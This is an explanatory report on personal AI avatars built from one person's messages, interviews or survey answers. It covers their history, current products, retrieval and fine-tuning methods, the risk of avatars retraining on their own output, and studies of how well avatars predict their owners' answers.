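# Personal AI avatars trained on an individual's data: fidelity, risks and social effects

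## What is a personal AI avatar?

A personal AI avatar is an interactive AI system built from one real person's data so that it can speak, decide or appear as that person. The data can be emails, published writing, recorded interviews, survey answers or a mix of these. Such systems are also called digital twins, AI clones, AI doubles and digital duplicates, though "twin" is contentious because it assumes a close likeness. In this report, the owner is the person the avatar represents, regardless of who holds the legal rights to it. A contact is anyone else who interacts with the avatar or whose messages appear in the owner's data.

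People want avatars for different reasons. A chief executive may not have time to meet a thousand employees, and an executive coach may want something to offer people who can't pay her fee. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother who gave a clone her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away.

### The boundaries of the term

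A personal AI avatar is built from one person's material, can respond to new input, and represents that person to somebody. *Towards the Digital Me* (Coll et al., 2025) describes roughly this kind of system, a virtual agent that mirrors a person's conversational style and holds conversations on their behalf.

An avatar differs from a personalised assistant because it represents its owner. TwinMind, an app described in Çıtak (2025), *TwinMind raises $5.7M to launch AI second brain for offline note-taking*, continuously records and transcribes the speech around its user, and turns it into notes, to-do lists and answers to the user's questions. An app like that may hold far more information about its user than most avatars hold about their owners, but it works for the user without ever speaking as them. The physicist César Hidalgo uses a looser definition in *Augmented Democracy*, under which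 the profile that Netflix or Spotify keeps of a customer already counts as a simple digital twin. This seems too loose to be useful. The profile predicts what the customer will like, which is part of an avatar's job, but other people don't interact with it in place of the customer.

A copied face or voice is not a personal AI avatar on its own, because it includes no model of what the person would say. A recorded video of someone's likeness, for example, can't answer questions. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes several such videos at Wasabi, a cloud storage company. An employee in Boston needed a video of the head of sales, who lives in Switzerland, so he generated one that showed the rather staid executive on a horse in a cowboy costume. Later, a marketing executive used her video avatar to address the Tokyo sales team in Japanese, and the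 chief marketing officer sent his to a board meeting he couldn't attend.

In practice, these categories overlap, and some products are both assistants and avatars. Harvard Business School has video avatars that look like its professors and also ask follow-up questions, so the copied face is only one part of the system. The avatars draw on the school's research and frameworks as well as each professor's own expertise, so their data does not come from one person alone.

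### The language model underneath

Most recent avatars run on a language model, a program that takes text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. The program picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The probabilities depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by running the model over an enormous body of text by many different people and adjusting them so that the fragment that actually came next gets a higher probability. Further training on examples of good answers makes the model usable in conversation. The result is a base model, and nothing in it is specifically about the owner. One person's lifetime of email is far too little text to train such a model from scratch, so the builder adapts an existing one to the owner, either by adding relevant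 passages from the owner's archive to the model's input when it answers (retrieval) or by continuing its training on the owner's data (fine-tuning).

An avatar of this kind therefore always draws on data from many people besides its owner. The World Economic Forum's 2021 article *You can now live for ever. (Your AI-powered twin, that is)* contrasts GPT-3, a language model that learned from everyone on the internet, with a digital twin that would learn from only one person. Today's avatars learn from both the internet and their owner. Where the owner's data doesn't settle what to say, the base model supplies something plausible, and the owner's contacts usually can't tell which parts it supplied.

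### Earlier proposals

The idea is much older than the models. Gordon Bell, a computer scientist at Microsoft, began storing records of his life on disk around 2000. In *Digital Immortality* (2001), Bell and Gray distinguished one-way immortality, in which a person's ideas survive in a durable form, as Aristotle's have, from two-way immortality, in which some part of the person goes on communicating and learning. They thought an archive of a person's speech could be used to make a compelling avatar that answers questions about that person's past. Their example, an Einstein built at Carnegie Mellon University, was an actor reading quotations from Einstein's writings in response to viewers' questions. They also recognized that the hard question was whether such a program could ever "learn" enough to stay current.

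Bell's own archive, MyLifeBits, held the raw material for an avatar, but it only searched and linked his records and didn't try to imitate him. Gemmell, Bell and Lueder (2006) report in *MyLifeBits* that it contained 245,371 items by late 2005, about 108 gigabytes. It was still growing, because the software captured every web page Bell visited, his chat sessions and telephone calls, and even his keystrokes and mouse clicks. The text of about 97,000 emails, arguably the most useful part for anyone who wanted to imitate him, took up only 0.3 gigabytes. The system's makers called it a "surrogate memory" and compared it to an assistant who forgets nothing.

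The following year, the philosopher Eric Steinhart imagined a detailed digital diary with an "animator" in *Survival as a Digital Ghost*. This program opens the diary at a chosen date and reconstructs what it was like to be the diarist then, for instance at age 10. In its weakest form, the animator is a conversational interface to the diary, and in stronger forms it simulates the diarist's psychology. The user's choice of date matters because most later products combine decades of material into one avatar without specifying which year's version of the person it should represent.

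Martine Rothblatt, an American entrepreneur, made much larger claims. Her "mindfile" is a digital database of a person's thoughts, memories, feelings and opinions. According to Macmillan's description of her 2014 book, *Virtually Human*, anyone who posts on Facebook, shares photographs or blogs is already making one. Her *What is Mindware?* describes a second component, "mindware", as software that thinks and feels as a human mind does and sets its parameters to match the mindfile. At that point, she holds, it becomes aware of itself. The example given is Bina48, a robot modelled on Rothblatt's wife that can converse and answer questions. Neither ability is evidence of consciousness, so the claim of self-awareness is best read as a promise. Her more durable points are her observation that people assemble the data without meaning to and her warning that mindware with careless or shallow settings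 would be severely dysfunctional.

*Emmortality*, a similar proposal, is more specific about how the program would learn. It would take in the owner's history and keep updating throughout the owner's life. From time to time, the program and the owner would answer the same random questions, and someone would adjust the program to match the owner where their answers differed slightly. These comparisons could not continue after the owner's death.

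Hidalgo wanted avatars for politics, an idea he dates to a conversation in Santiago de Chile in January 2018. He thought citizens had too little attention to vote directly on every bill. In a TED talk, he said the US House of Representatives considered more than 6,000 bills in a single Congress and the Senate more than 3,000. He therefore proposed giving each citizen a software agent that predicts how they would vote. It would learn from passive data (reading habits, purchases, social media), active data (questionnaires, psychological tests) and its owner's corrections of wrong predictions. Owners would choose the prediction algorithm from an open marketplace and decide whether the agent votes automatically or asks them before every vote. Hidalgo suggested unofficial experiments whose results would bind nobody, and he thought the technology of the day "not yet ready" for competent digital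 twins.

Language models have since made the experiment possible. In *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo fine-tuned them on people's preferences among policies from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual choices better than the crude assumption that voters always back the proposals of the candidate on their own side.

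Meanwhile, two companies tried to sell avatars to families and made opposite choices. One of them, HereAfter AI, grew out of a chatbot that its founder, James Vlahos, made from recordings of his dying father. Its app prompted the owner to record stories aloud and labeled each one. When a relative asked about college, software matched the question to the labels and played the best recording. In Freethink's *Chatting with my own HereAfter*, a reporter tried the app on himself and found that his avatar could say only what he had already recorded; at one point it had no answer to his own question. Such an avatar learns only in the sense that the owner can add recordings. It is a borderline case under the definition because it accepts new questions but can answer them only with existing recordings. An advantage of this limitation was that the avatar couldn't attribute to the owner anything the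 owner never said, although it could play the wrong story. HereAfter has since closed, and its *It's time for us to say goodbye* explains how customers can request their recordings.

Mind Bank AI had a much more ambitious plan. Its twin would interview the owner over a lifetime, build a model of how the owner thinks, and apply it to situations the owner had never faced. In the Council for Inclusive Capitalism's *Mind Bank Ai*, the company uses marketing language, promising insight into the user's "cognitive, biometric and genetic states" and "immortality through data". The World Economic Forum article was more restrained, and stated that the twin would not grow or change as its owner would. It also quoted an outside scientist from Amazon's Alexa team who thought that generating novel things for the twin to say would be a big problem. Current language models have largely solved that problem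 because they produce novel, fluent text on demand, but it is much harder to check whether the owner would have produced the same text.

### Avatars in use

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, used Anthropic's model Claude to build an agent from his podcast interviews, his public writing and a body of internal communications, The Straits Times reports. He called it the "Jeremy Allaire skill" and first used it to draft text. He liked the drafts enough to open it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can now try a proposal on the avatar before they bring it to him. The tool changed little technically, but it became an avatar when other people began to talk to it in his place. Allaire himself made the judgement that it captures his thinking.

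Lenny Rachitsky, who writes a newsletter on product management with more than 1.2 million subscribers, sends people who want his advice to Lennybot, his AI avatar. Lennybot's material is his podcast transcripts, according to the newsletter Braun & Brains. When a Straits Times writer called it about an imaginary peanut brittle company and named children as her customers, a voice much like Rachitsky's replied that her real customers were the parents. The answer is sensible, but many competent advisers would give it, so it is little evidence of whether Rachitsky would have. Lennybot has about 100 conversations a day, which is few relative to his readership. Rachitsky is not a neutral judge of its quality, since he became an adviser to Delphi, the company whose tool he used.

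Delphi calls itself a "digital cloning platform that captures your thinking" in The Decoder's *AI startup Delphi wants to create digital clones of influencers*. According to Fast Company's *Meet Delphi, an AI startup that lets experts turn themselves into chatbots* (2025), Delphi's customers tend to be people who already have a large following, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Sentience is for people without an audience. It draws on its owner's emails, Slack messages, Apple Notes and social media, and both assists and imitates them. It launched in March 2026 with $6.5 million from investors. Its founder, Sam Kececi, calls it "the digital version of you, but with perfect memory", which is close to how Bell and his colleagues described MyLifeBits twenty years earlier, though Sentience adds the imitation. A reporter for Fast Company used it for about a week and called it the most natural-sounding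 chatbot she had ever talked to, able to copy her writing quirks and predict her opinions on design news. This is one person's impression without any comparison, though it doesn't come from the company. She learned of the plan for Sentience to "eventually operate on your behalf" from Kececi's avatar, which she interviewed before she met him.

Other launches have followed the same pattern. Greg Buzek, a retail analyst, has charged $30 a month since January 2026 for a chatbot version of himself. Talk2Me, which licenses celebrity twins, offers one of the doctor Karan Rajan, and R&D World's *The (AI twin of the) doctor is in* repeats the claim that the twin "only knows and synthesizes what the human creator feeds it". That can't be literally true if the twin runs on a general language model, as seems likely. Ask Me Anything's *A personal AI built from your own words* is more candid, promising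 to label every reply as known, inferred or unknown.

It is unclear how many people use personal AI avatars. The available figures come from owners and vendors, and some are very small. Ask Me Anything's own counter showed 66 avatars. When Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his students meetings with his AI double, he found that they wanted to meet him instead.

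### What the proposals leave open

These proposals leave open which version of the person the avatar should copy. Rachitsky was speaking to an audience in his podcast transcripts, whereas a Slack archive contains what someone wrote at work, perhaps while tired or annoyed. Owners who choose the training material can choose material that flatters them, and may prefer the resulting avatar to an accurate one.

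An avatar that faithfully copied a person's messages would also copy their bad habits, though the base model has tendencies of its own and may smooth the person's habits away. In the World Economic Forum article, the philosopher Susan Schneider worried that a single piece of data could distort the whole avatar and leave a relative wondering whether grandpa would really do this.

Allaire's avatar saves him time, but his employees spend some of theirs talking to software. Anyone who connects an inbox to an avatar also hands over emails from people who never agreed to it. Bell and Gray listed the rights of those people among their unresolved issues in 2001, then went back to working mostly on capture and storage.

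## How is an avatar built from personal data, and how does it keep learning?

Building an avatar mostly means choosing which text to give the base model before it writes a reply. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete account of one build in *Who are you?*, including the cost of each message. They made an avatar of their lead author and had it chat with his friends, who had to work out which of two players was really him.

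### Following one message

The lead author began with 434,085 messages sent and received between 2013 and 2024 on six platforms. He read his iMessages from a database on his Mac, exported his WhatsApp chats from the app, and requested the rest from Meta, Tinder and Hinge. The dating apps returned only his side of each conversation. He had written 38.9% of the messages. The others came from his 2,949 correspondents, and he kept them because a reply often makes little sense without the message it answers.

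Then he cleaned the archive. He put names and timestamps into one format, replaced the names with codes, and removed links, pictures, automated notices and anything he judged too sensitive. This meant rereading exchanges with former partners and with friends who had since died, a burden that product descriptions tend to leave out. Software then split the conversations into chunks of 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). It converted each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The indexing took about four hours.

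Suppose a friend types a suggestion for getting a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, one of the game's set topics. The system converts the current chat into a vector too, then fetches the 50 chunks closest to it in about a second. The archive presumably has nothing about elephants on roofs, so these chunks mostly serve as samples of how the owner talks when making plans with someone.

The software then adds a description of the owner in three parts: adjectives based on his scores in a 120-question personality test, a list of his writing habits, and a 2,400-word autobiography that he wrote in an hour. The autobiography was necessary because people seldom tell their friends basic facts that the friends already know. The list of habits also fixed some misreadings. For example, the model treated "ok2", which is Indonesian slang, as a typo until an explanation was added to the list. The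 personality scores seemed the least useful part, although the researchers never tested the parts separately.

The resulting prompt was about 31,000 tokens, of which 25,000 were old messages. The base model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, took around 11 seconds to draft a reply, which cost 3.9 cents. The software then added a delay and displayed the reply at typing speed.

A person, rather than an automatic filter, watched every chat, ready to stop it if the avatar revealed something private. That never happened in these short games. A product with many users would need software to do this, and Wellyanto and colleagues argue that instructions in the prompt are not enough because a determined user can bypass them. Their own prompt forbade repeated messages, but players still complained about repetition.

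If the owner wants a voice or a face, other models convert the finished text into speech that resembles the owner's and animate an image to match. This affects how the reply comes across but not its wording. Coll et al. leave voice and appearance out of their design, as problems that other researchers have worked on.

The choice of archive strongly affects an avatar's manner. An early prototype that drew only on the owner's WhatsApp messages, which were mostly to family, was polite and reserved, and one that drew only on Tinder was aggressively flirty. The final version pooled all six platforms. Coll et al. instead have the base model write each reply twice. The first draft settles the content. For the second, the model is given up to 50 earlier dialogues between the owner and that contact and rewrites the draft in the same style. If there are none, it uses the owner's latest 50 messages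 to other people. This approach seems better for people who write differently to different contacts, although neither team compared the two.

### Prompt, retrieval or fine-tuning

A builder could skip the search step and put everything in the prompt. This works well for material that is short and always relevant, like an autobiography. *PersonaTwin* (Chen, Lalor and colleagues, 2025) organises such a prompt into demographic, behavioural and psychological layers, each with its own template. A template can include a hint about how to use a fact, such as what high anxiety implies for a visit to the doctor.

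An entire archive can be too long for a prompt. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a much smaller collection, 72,652 messages from ten years of one volunteer's conversations, but it still came to about 1.16 million tokens, more than the one million that Gemini 1.5 Pro could take. If the price rose in proportion to length, a prompt of a million tokens would have cost about $1.26 per reply instead of 3.9 cents.

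Retrieval avoids most of that expense and needs no training, but the avatar can use only what the search finds. Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) found in *IMPersona* that ordinary retrieval often returned disjointed or outdated memories, so they built a memory with three tiers. A language model summarises individual conversations, combines related summaries, and then writes general statements such as "competitive quiz bowl participation (2018-2020)". During a chat, the program keeps the general statements in the model's context and retrieves the detailed memories beneath them when they look relevant.

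Fine-tuning trains the model on the person's data. Shi and colleagues turned message histories into training examples, each pairing a conversation up to some point with the reply the person actually sent. They used LoRA, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. With as few as 500 examples, the fine-tuned models matched the best of their prompted models at passing for the person. Fine-tuning a small model once cost less than $5 in computing. However, the resulting avatars jumped between topics. The researchers attribute this to real conversations responding to events outside the chat, so a model trained only on the text learns the changes of subject without the events that caused them.

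Guo and colleagues compared fine-tuning, retrieval and a combination of the two on their volunteer's archive. Fine-tuning helped more with everyday chat, where brevity and tone matter, and retrieval helped more with questions about opinions and preferences. Combining them worked best, though acquaintances still preferred the volunteer's real answers. The methods could also give different answers to the same question, which is a concern for anyone who relies on only one. Asked about films and television, the fine-tuned avatar claimed to like mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval avatar preferred action and fantasy, and the combined one named science fiction, "like Interstellar". All three had access to the same archive, and a stranger would find any of these answers plausible.

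Fine-tuning can also teach a model facts if the builder prepares the text for it. *Tuning LLMs by RAG Principles* (2025) converted documents into questions and answers before training on them. On a set of journal entries, the tuned model's answers beat those of a model with the documents in its prompt about 67% of the time for questions about details and 73% for questions about the entries as a whole. Both models are old now, and a journal is easier to turn into questions than a decade of chat messages.

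Data is easiest to remove from a prompt or an index. Once the owner deletes the sentence or passage, the next reply can't draw on it. Wellyanto and colleagues destroyed the index and the processed messages when they finished their study, so nobody can run that avatar again. Removing data from a fine-tuned model is harder, because training spreads the influence of a single email across all the additional weights. The reliable way to remove the email is to discard those weights and train new ones on an archive without it. This costs one owner a few dollars each time, but a company serving many thousands of owners might be reluctant to pay for it. Combined systems like the one in *Fast and Accurate* (2026) use the same history in both the trained weights and the database, so data has to be removed from both.

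Retrieval also loses some of its advantage once the system writes summaries. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) points out that deleting a stored summary doesn't automatically delete later entries that drew on it. In a three-tier memory, a fact from a deleted message could survive in a general statement two tiers up, and someone would have to trace it there to remove it.

### Learning after the avatar is in use

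The simplest kind of continued learning is to add new messages to the archive and index them. *Towards the Digital Me* describes a more elaborate system, which logs each chat with the time and participants and uses a classifier to label the emotions in it. After the conversation, GPT-4o writes a short reflection on it. A wristband supplies heart rate, stress, sleep and activity data, which the system condenses into hourly and daily summaries. Only summaries and marked deviations enter the long-term record.

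This record grows quickly, so the system chooses among memories by scoring each one for relevance to the current message, importance and recency, and adding the three scores with equal weight. The recency score has two parts. One shrinks by 10% for every unit of time since the memory was formed and counts for 40% of the score. The other shrinks by 40% for every unit since the system last retrieved the memory and counts for 60%. Coll et al. chose these numbers by trial and error. GPT-4o rates importance from 0 to 10, and its ratings of 22 example memories fell within a standard deviation of those from 73 people. But those people were also guessing what mattered to somebody else, so the comparison can't show that the ratings match the owner's.

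In a modest demonstration by Coll et al., a fictional man called "Martin" exchanged simulated messages with a fictional friend over five days, during which he lost interest in football and took up the gym. Afterwards the avatar correctly talked about the gym, while plain GPT-4o with a fixed description of Martin still produced enthusiastic replies about football. This is roughly what one would expect, since only the avatar had access to the messages. The demonstration included no wearable data, and Coll et al. state that it was not a formal experiment.

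Corrections from the owner are a more direct source, and learning from them has been measured, though in assistants rather than avatars. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that keeps short notes about each user. Before it acts, it searches the notes and asks the user a question if it finds nothing relevant. After it acts, the user can correct it ("Actually, I like Sprite most now"). If a language model judges that the correction contains anything worth keeping, the agent rewrites the closest existing note or adds a new one.

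A language model simulated the users, including 40 for the household tasks, each with written preferences. The agents learned these preferences and took a test. Then the researchers changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and tested them again. In the second test, an agent that could only ask questions beforehand succeeded on 35.7% of the household tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory. The question-only agent already had a note about the user's favourite drink, so nothing prompted it to ask. Agents that received corrections succeeded on 68.3%, and adding questions raised this only to 68.8%. In a set of shopping tasks, the question-only agent partly recovered, so outdated notes don't always reduce performance this much.

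Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that if a user's preferences change K times over a long run of tasks, an agent without corrections keeps making mistakes for as long as the run lasts, whereas one that updates at the first error after each change makes only about K mistakes. This assumes that somebody notices the error. An assistant's user sees the wrong drink arrive, but an avatar's mistake goes to a contact, who may not recognise it, and the owner may never see the conversation.

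One way around this is to learn from messages that the owner still writes personally. In *From Atom to Community* (2026), an agent simulates a user's choice between two items, compares it with the user's actual choice, and revises its notes. An avatar could do the same with replies by drafting its own before it sees the owner's. This would be a more continuous version of the comparison that *Emmortality* proposed, but it would work only while the owner keeps writing.

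Systems also have to decide how far a correction extends. If the owner says "no jokes with this client", that might be a rule for one email, for one client or for all business correspondence. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a design that tries to identify lasting corrections during ordinary use and exclude those that apply only to the current task. *AdaMem* (2026) sets a related test in which the agent receives weekly corrections and sometimes has to infer from them alone what kinds of things the user wants it to remember.

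Whether memory makes agents better over time depends on what they have to learn. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), agents with memory improved relative to agents without it over 20 sessions, and users had to put in less effort. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tested four memory systems on how a user wants an assistant to interact with them, and the ones that used retrieval did no better than no memory. Sometimes they had stored the right preference but failed to retrieve it. Even when the researchers supplied the right preference directly, the model was hard to shift from its default manner. The second result is probably more relevant to avatars, which have to reproduce a person's manner as well as facts such as their favourite drinks.

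The remaining option, periodic retraining, is the least tested. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) calls it costly to keep fine-tuning a model as preferences drift, and recommends external memory instead. Judging by the $5 figure, the computing is probably affordable for a small model, but someone also has to prepare the new data and check the result. To decide when to retrain, Wellyanto and colleagues propose that the product occasionally ask a friend to guess whether a message came from the owner or the avatar, and refresh the data when the friend can tell too easily. None of these studies followed a real owner and a learning avatar side by side for even a few months.

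### When the owner changes

After a person changes, most of their archive may still reflect who they were before. Suppose someone with ten years of messages becomes religious or stops drinking, and the builder retrains the avatar on the whole archive a year later. If the person wrote at a steady rate, ten elevenths of the text comes from before the change.

Old material can be useful, which complicates the obvious fix of dropping it. Guo and colleagues gave their best avatar between one and ten years of the volunteer's most recent messages. As they added years, up to about eight, its replies shared more wording with the volunteer's real ones. After that, the overlap levelled off or fell slightly. The result comes from one person and an automatic measure of word overlap, so it doesn't establish eight years as a rule. Someone who had recently divorced might need a much shorter history on some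 subjects and no cutoff on others.

Favouring recent memories is a softer version of the same fix, but it can fail depending on how recency is calculated. With time counted in days, the recency formula in *Towards the Digital Me* gives a score of 0.62 to a memory formed 30 days ago but retrieved a moment ago, and 0.28 to one formed five days ago and not retrieved since. So a topic that contacts keep raising keeps a high recency score, even if the owner lost interest in it weeks ago.

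*PersonaTwin* has a firmer rule that newer statements override older ones, which the system keeps but tags as possibly out of date. The researchers tested the framework on survey answers from more than 8,500 people, but not on people who changed, so it's unclear how well the rule works. It would presumably handle a new address well, but let a statement made in a bad mood override a more typical one.

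Most memory systems record what a user said or did but not what it implies about the user now, which *HabitusMem* (2026) identifies as a deeper problem. A gift bought for a friend, for instance, reveals little about the buyer's own taste. The paper proposes storing beliefs about the user and how strongly the history supports them. Summaries require fewer resources but introduce errors of their own. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can shift the strength of a preference. "Avoids meat, except at his mother's" might become "mostly vegetarian" and then "vegetarian", even though the user hasn't changed his mind.

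### Two sets of experiences

An avatar has conversations that its owner takes no part in. A contact might tell the avatar about a death in the family and then meet the owner, who hasn't heard and makes a cheerful remark about the holidays. Or the avatar might agree to one deadline and the owner to a different one. Wellyanto and colleagues call this the problem of reconciling concurrent "lives" and leave it unsolved.

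The owner could read the avatar's conversations, but would have time for only a few. Lennybot, the avatar of the newsletter writer Rachitsky, has about 100 a day. At five minutes each, reading them all would take more than eight hours, so he would do better to answer the questions himself. A daily summary is more realistic, but it can leave out an important promise the avatar made.

The avatar also needs updates from its owner. If the owner changes a deadline over lunch and nobody records it, the avatar will keep repeating the old one. Commitments and facts are probably easier to keep current, since software can list them and ask the owner to confirm each one. Opinions are harder. An avatar's answers on some question may shift after it has argued about it with 300 people, and while the same arguments might have persuaded the owner, the owner never heard them. A cautious design would let these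 conversations update the avatar's information about its contacts, but would change its record of the owner's opinions only if the owner agrees.

### When the avatar's messages enter its own archive

If an avatar sends replies through its owner's accounts, they end up in the same archive as the owner's own replies. Retraining the avatar on that archive then means training it partly on its own output. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate the effect.

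Take a trait that one can score from 0 to 1, say how warm someone's messages are. Let h be the owner's true value and s the avatar's current value. Let f, which is below 1, be the share of the training text that the avatar wrote, and let b be the base model's pull, the amount by which it makes the avatar's writing warmer at each update. If retraining sets the avatar to the average of its training text, then

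s(next) = (1 − f)h + f(s + b)

The avatar stops changing when s(next) equals s, which happens at s = h + fb/(1 − f), leaving a lasting error of fb/(1 − f). With b = 0.1, the error is 0.1 if the avatar wrote half the text (f = 0.5) and 0.4 if it wrote four fifths (f = 0.8). In the second case, an owner at 0.5 would end up with an avatar at 0.9. The error builds gradually. If the avatar starts out accurate and f = 0.8, the error is 0.08 after one update, 0.27 after five and 0.36 after ten, so an owner who checked only the first update would see little wrong.

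High values of f are quite possible. In *Who are you?*, the lead author sent about 40 messages a day. An avatar that had 100 conversations a day, with ten replies in each, would send 1,000 replies. If the training text came only from the period after launch, f would be about 0.96. The formula would then give an error of 2.4, which is impossible on a scale that stops at 1.

The problem is the assumption that b stays constant. More plausibly, the base model pulls the avatar towards its own default style, and the pull weakens as the avatar gets closer. Suppose the default is 1 and each update closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so that the first pull is again 0.1. The lasting error is then 0.08 at f = 0.5, 0.22 at f = 0.8 and 0.41 at f = 0.96. These errors are smaller, but at f = 0.96 the avatar still ends up closer to the base model's default than to its owner. The calculation also assumes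 that f is the same at every update, that the owner's own messages reflect h exactly, and that h doesn't change, though it would if owners came to imitate their avatars.

Experiments on other kinds of agents support the general worry. In *Memory Contagion* (2026), one agent learned to write long answers because its evaluator favoured them. A later agent that drew on the first one's stored work also wrote long answers, although its own evaluator had no such bias. The effect was detectable when only 20% of the stored memories were biased, though it didn't appear in every system. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) reports that errors in stored runs similarly carried over into later tasks.

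False facts can persist in the same way. If an avatar once gives the wrong graduation year and the system stores it, a search for the owner's education will find it again. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) explains that filtering by relevance or recency doesn't help, because the wrong year is just as relevant and recent as the right one. It proposes storing a statement only if its source supports it.

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions from a store of records and write their answers back into it, mostly using invented facts. Most runs ended with the store either nearly all true or nearly all false, rather than settling at a moderate error rate, and the direction was set within the first few steps. When most of the store was already false, a filter that admitted only consistent records made matters worse, because the false records agreed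 with each other. How much verified facts helped depended more on when they were added than on how many there were. For an owner, this suggests checking an avatar's claims soon after launch.

The best defence against the style problem is to label every avatar-written message when it is sent and leave it out of the training text. With perfect labels, f and the error are both zero. Imperfect labels still help a lot. If the avatar wrote 80% of the text and 90% of that is labelled and removed, the error in the simple model falls from 0.4 to 0.04.

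Some messages are hard to label, such as a draft that the owner changed by two words and sent. The owner approved it but might never have written it, so the safest course is to train only on the owner's changes. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, marking where a record came from made a difference only when the mark tracked whether the record was true, so labeling a message "written by the avatar" may achieve little if the model still uses the text as evidence about the owner. The system has to keep the avatar's messages searchable, because the owner and the avatar both need a record of what the avatar promised, but exclude them from the material that defines how the owner talks and thinks.

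## How well does an avatar predict its owner's answers?

The most direct way to test an avatar is to ask it and its owner the same questions and compare the answers. Researchers mostly do this with surveys, because survey answers are easy to score and thousands of people can take part. They usually build the avatars from interviews or earlier survey answers, so the findings are only a rough guide to how well an avatar built from someone's messages would do.

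### Two encouraging results

Park and colleagues built avatars of more than 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews (*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). They put each transcript into a language model's prompt and asked the model to answer as that person would on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports that these avatars reached a relative accuracy of 85%.

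The 85% figure measures the avatars' accuracy relative to their owners' consistency, not the share of answers they got right. Park and colleagues had the participants answer the same questions again two weeks later, then divided each avatar's accuracy by its owner's. If an owner repeats 80% of their own answers and the avatar matches 68%, the relative accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. The adjustment is reasonable because an avatar shouldn't be penalized for missing an answer that its owner might not give twice.

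*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites figures from a later version of the study. Relative accuracy on the General Social Survey was 83% with the interview alone, about nine points higher than the 74% for a model that had only demographic facts. Adding survey answers to the interview raised it to 86%. The avatars did less well on a personality questionnaire (80%) and in economic games, where participants make decisions about money (66%).

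The other hopeful result comes from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. It contains the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. Avatars with access to these answers scored 72% on questions that the researchers had held back. That is 88% of what the participants themselves scored when they answered the same questions again, which implies that the participants scored about 82%.

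Peng and colleagues questioned both results. Park and colleagues' data aren't public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions. The first test of Twin-2K-500 didn't compare the avatars with a model given only demographic facts, and the avatars reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in the human data. Both teams also used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the base model's training data.

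### Accuracy and correlation

Most of the later studies use two scores. Individual-level accuracy measures how close an avatar's answers are to its owner's:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between avatar and owner) / (range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, the range is 6. If the owner answers 5 and the avatar answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

This score can be high even for uninformed guesses. Suppose owners' answers are spread evenly along a continuous scale. An avatar that always chose the midpoint would miss by a quarter of the scale on average, so it would score 0.75 with no information about the owners. An accuracy figure therefore means little without knowing what a guess would have scored on the same questions.

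Correlation across people measures whether, on a given question, owners who give higher answers also have avatars that give higher answers. A score of 1 means the avatars' answers rise exactly in step with the owners', and 0 means the two are unrelated. Avatars that always choose the midpoint score 0 because their answers are the same for every owner.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two demographically similar people who rate how much they feel a lack of control. The first answers 2 out of 7 and the second answers 4. A model given only their demographic facts might predict 3 for both. A model given all their earlier answers might predict 3 for the first and 5 for the second. Every prediction is one point off, so both models have an accuracy of 0.833. But only the second model correctly predicts that the second person feels less in control than the first.

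A real question in the study, about lack of control, produced a similar result. Adding the personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Which score matters more depends on how the avatar is used. A company that wants to know which customers are most likely to buy needs correlation. Accuracy is more relevant to a contact, who usually deals with one avatar and wants to know what its owner thinks. In the example, the person who answered 4 has an avatar that answers 5, and the contact has no second avatar to compare it with.

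Some studies also correlate an avatar's answers with its owner's across questions, separately for each person. Park and colleagues did this and found a much higher correlation than later studies that compare people. A high correlation is easier to get this way because nearly everyone agrees more strongly with some statements than with others, so a model can get much of the pattern right by knowing how people in general respond.

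### The mega-study

Between April and June 2025, Peng and colleagues, most of them at Columbia University, ran 19 new studies with the Twin-2K-500 participants. The studies covered subjects ranging from hiring algorithms and privacy to luxury goods and political donations, and 1,784 people took part in at least one. The researchers pre-registered 164 outcomes, meaning they publicly recorded what they would measure before collecting the data.

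Each avatar consisted of the base model GPT-4.1 with its owner's earlier answers in the prompt, about 30,000 tokens. The answers covered demographics, personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and shopping choices. Each avatar then took the same survey as its owner, with the same version of any question whose wording varied between participants.

For comparison, the researchers ran the same model with only 14 demographic facts about each person, and again with an empty profile. They also generated random answers without any model.

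| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Participants spent nearly two and a half hours answering the earlier questions. Giving the model those answers raised its accuracy by 0.014 compared with an empty profile and by 0.002 compared with a profile of demographic facts, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. On a seven-point scale, the full avatars were off by about 1.5 points on average, while the model with no personal data was off by about 1.6.

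Correlation improved more, so the personal data helped to distinguish people. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. But the average was only 0.197, which means that differences between avatars account for roughly 4% (0.197 squared) of the differences between their owners. The empty profile scored above zero only because some participants saw different versions of a question, and the wording affected the model's answers.

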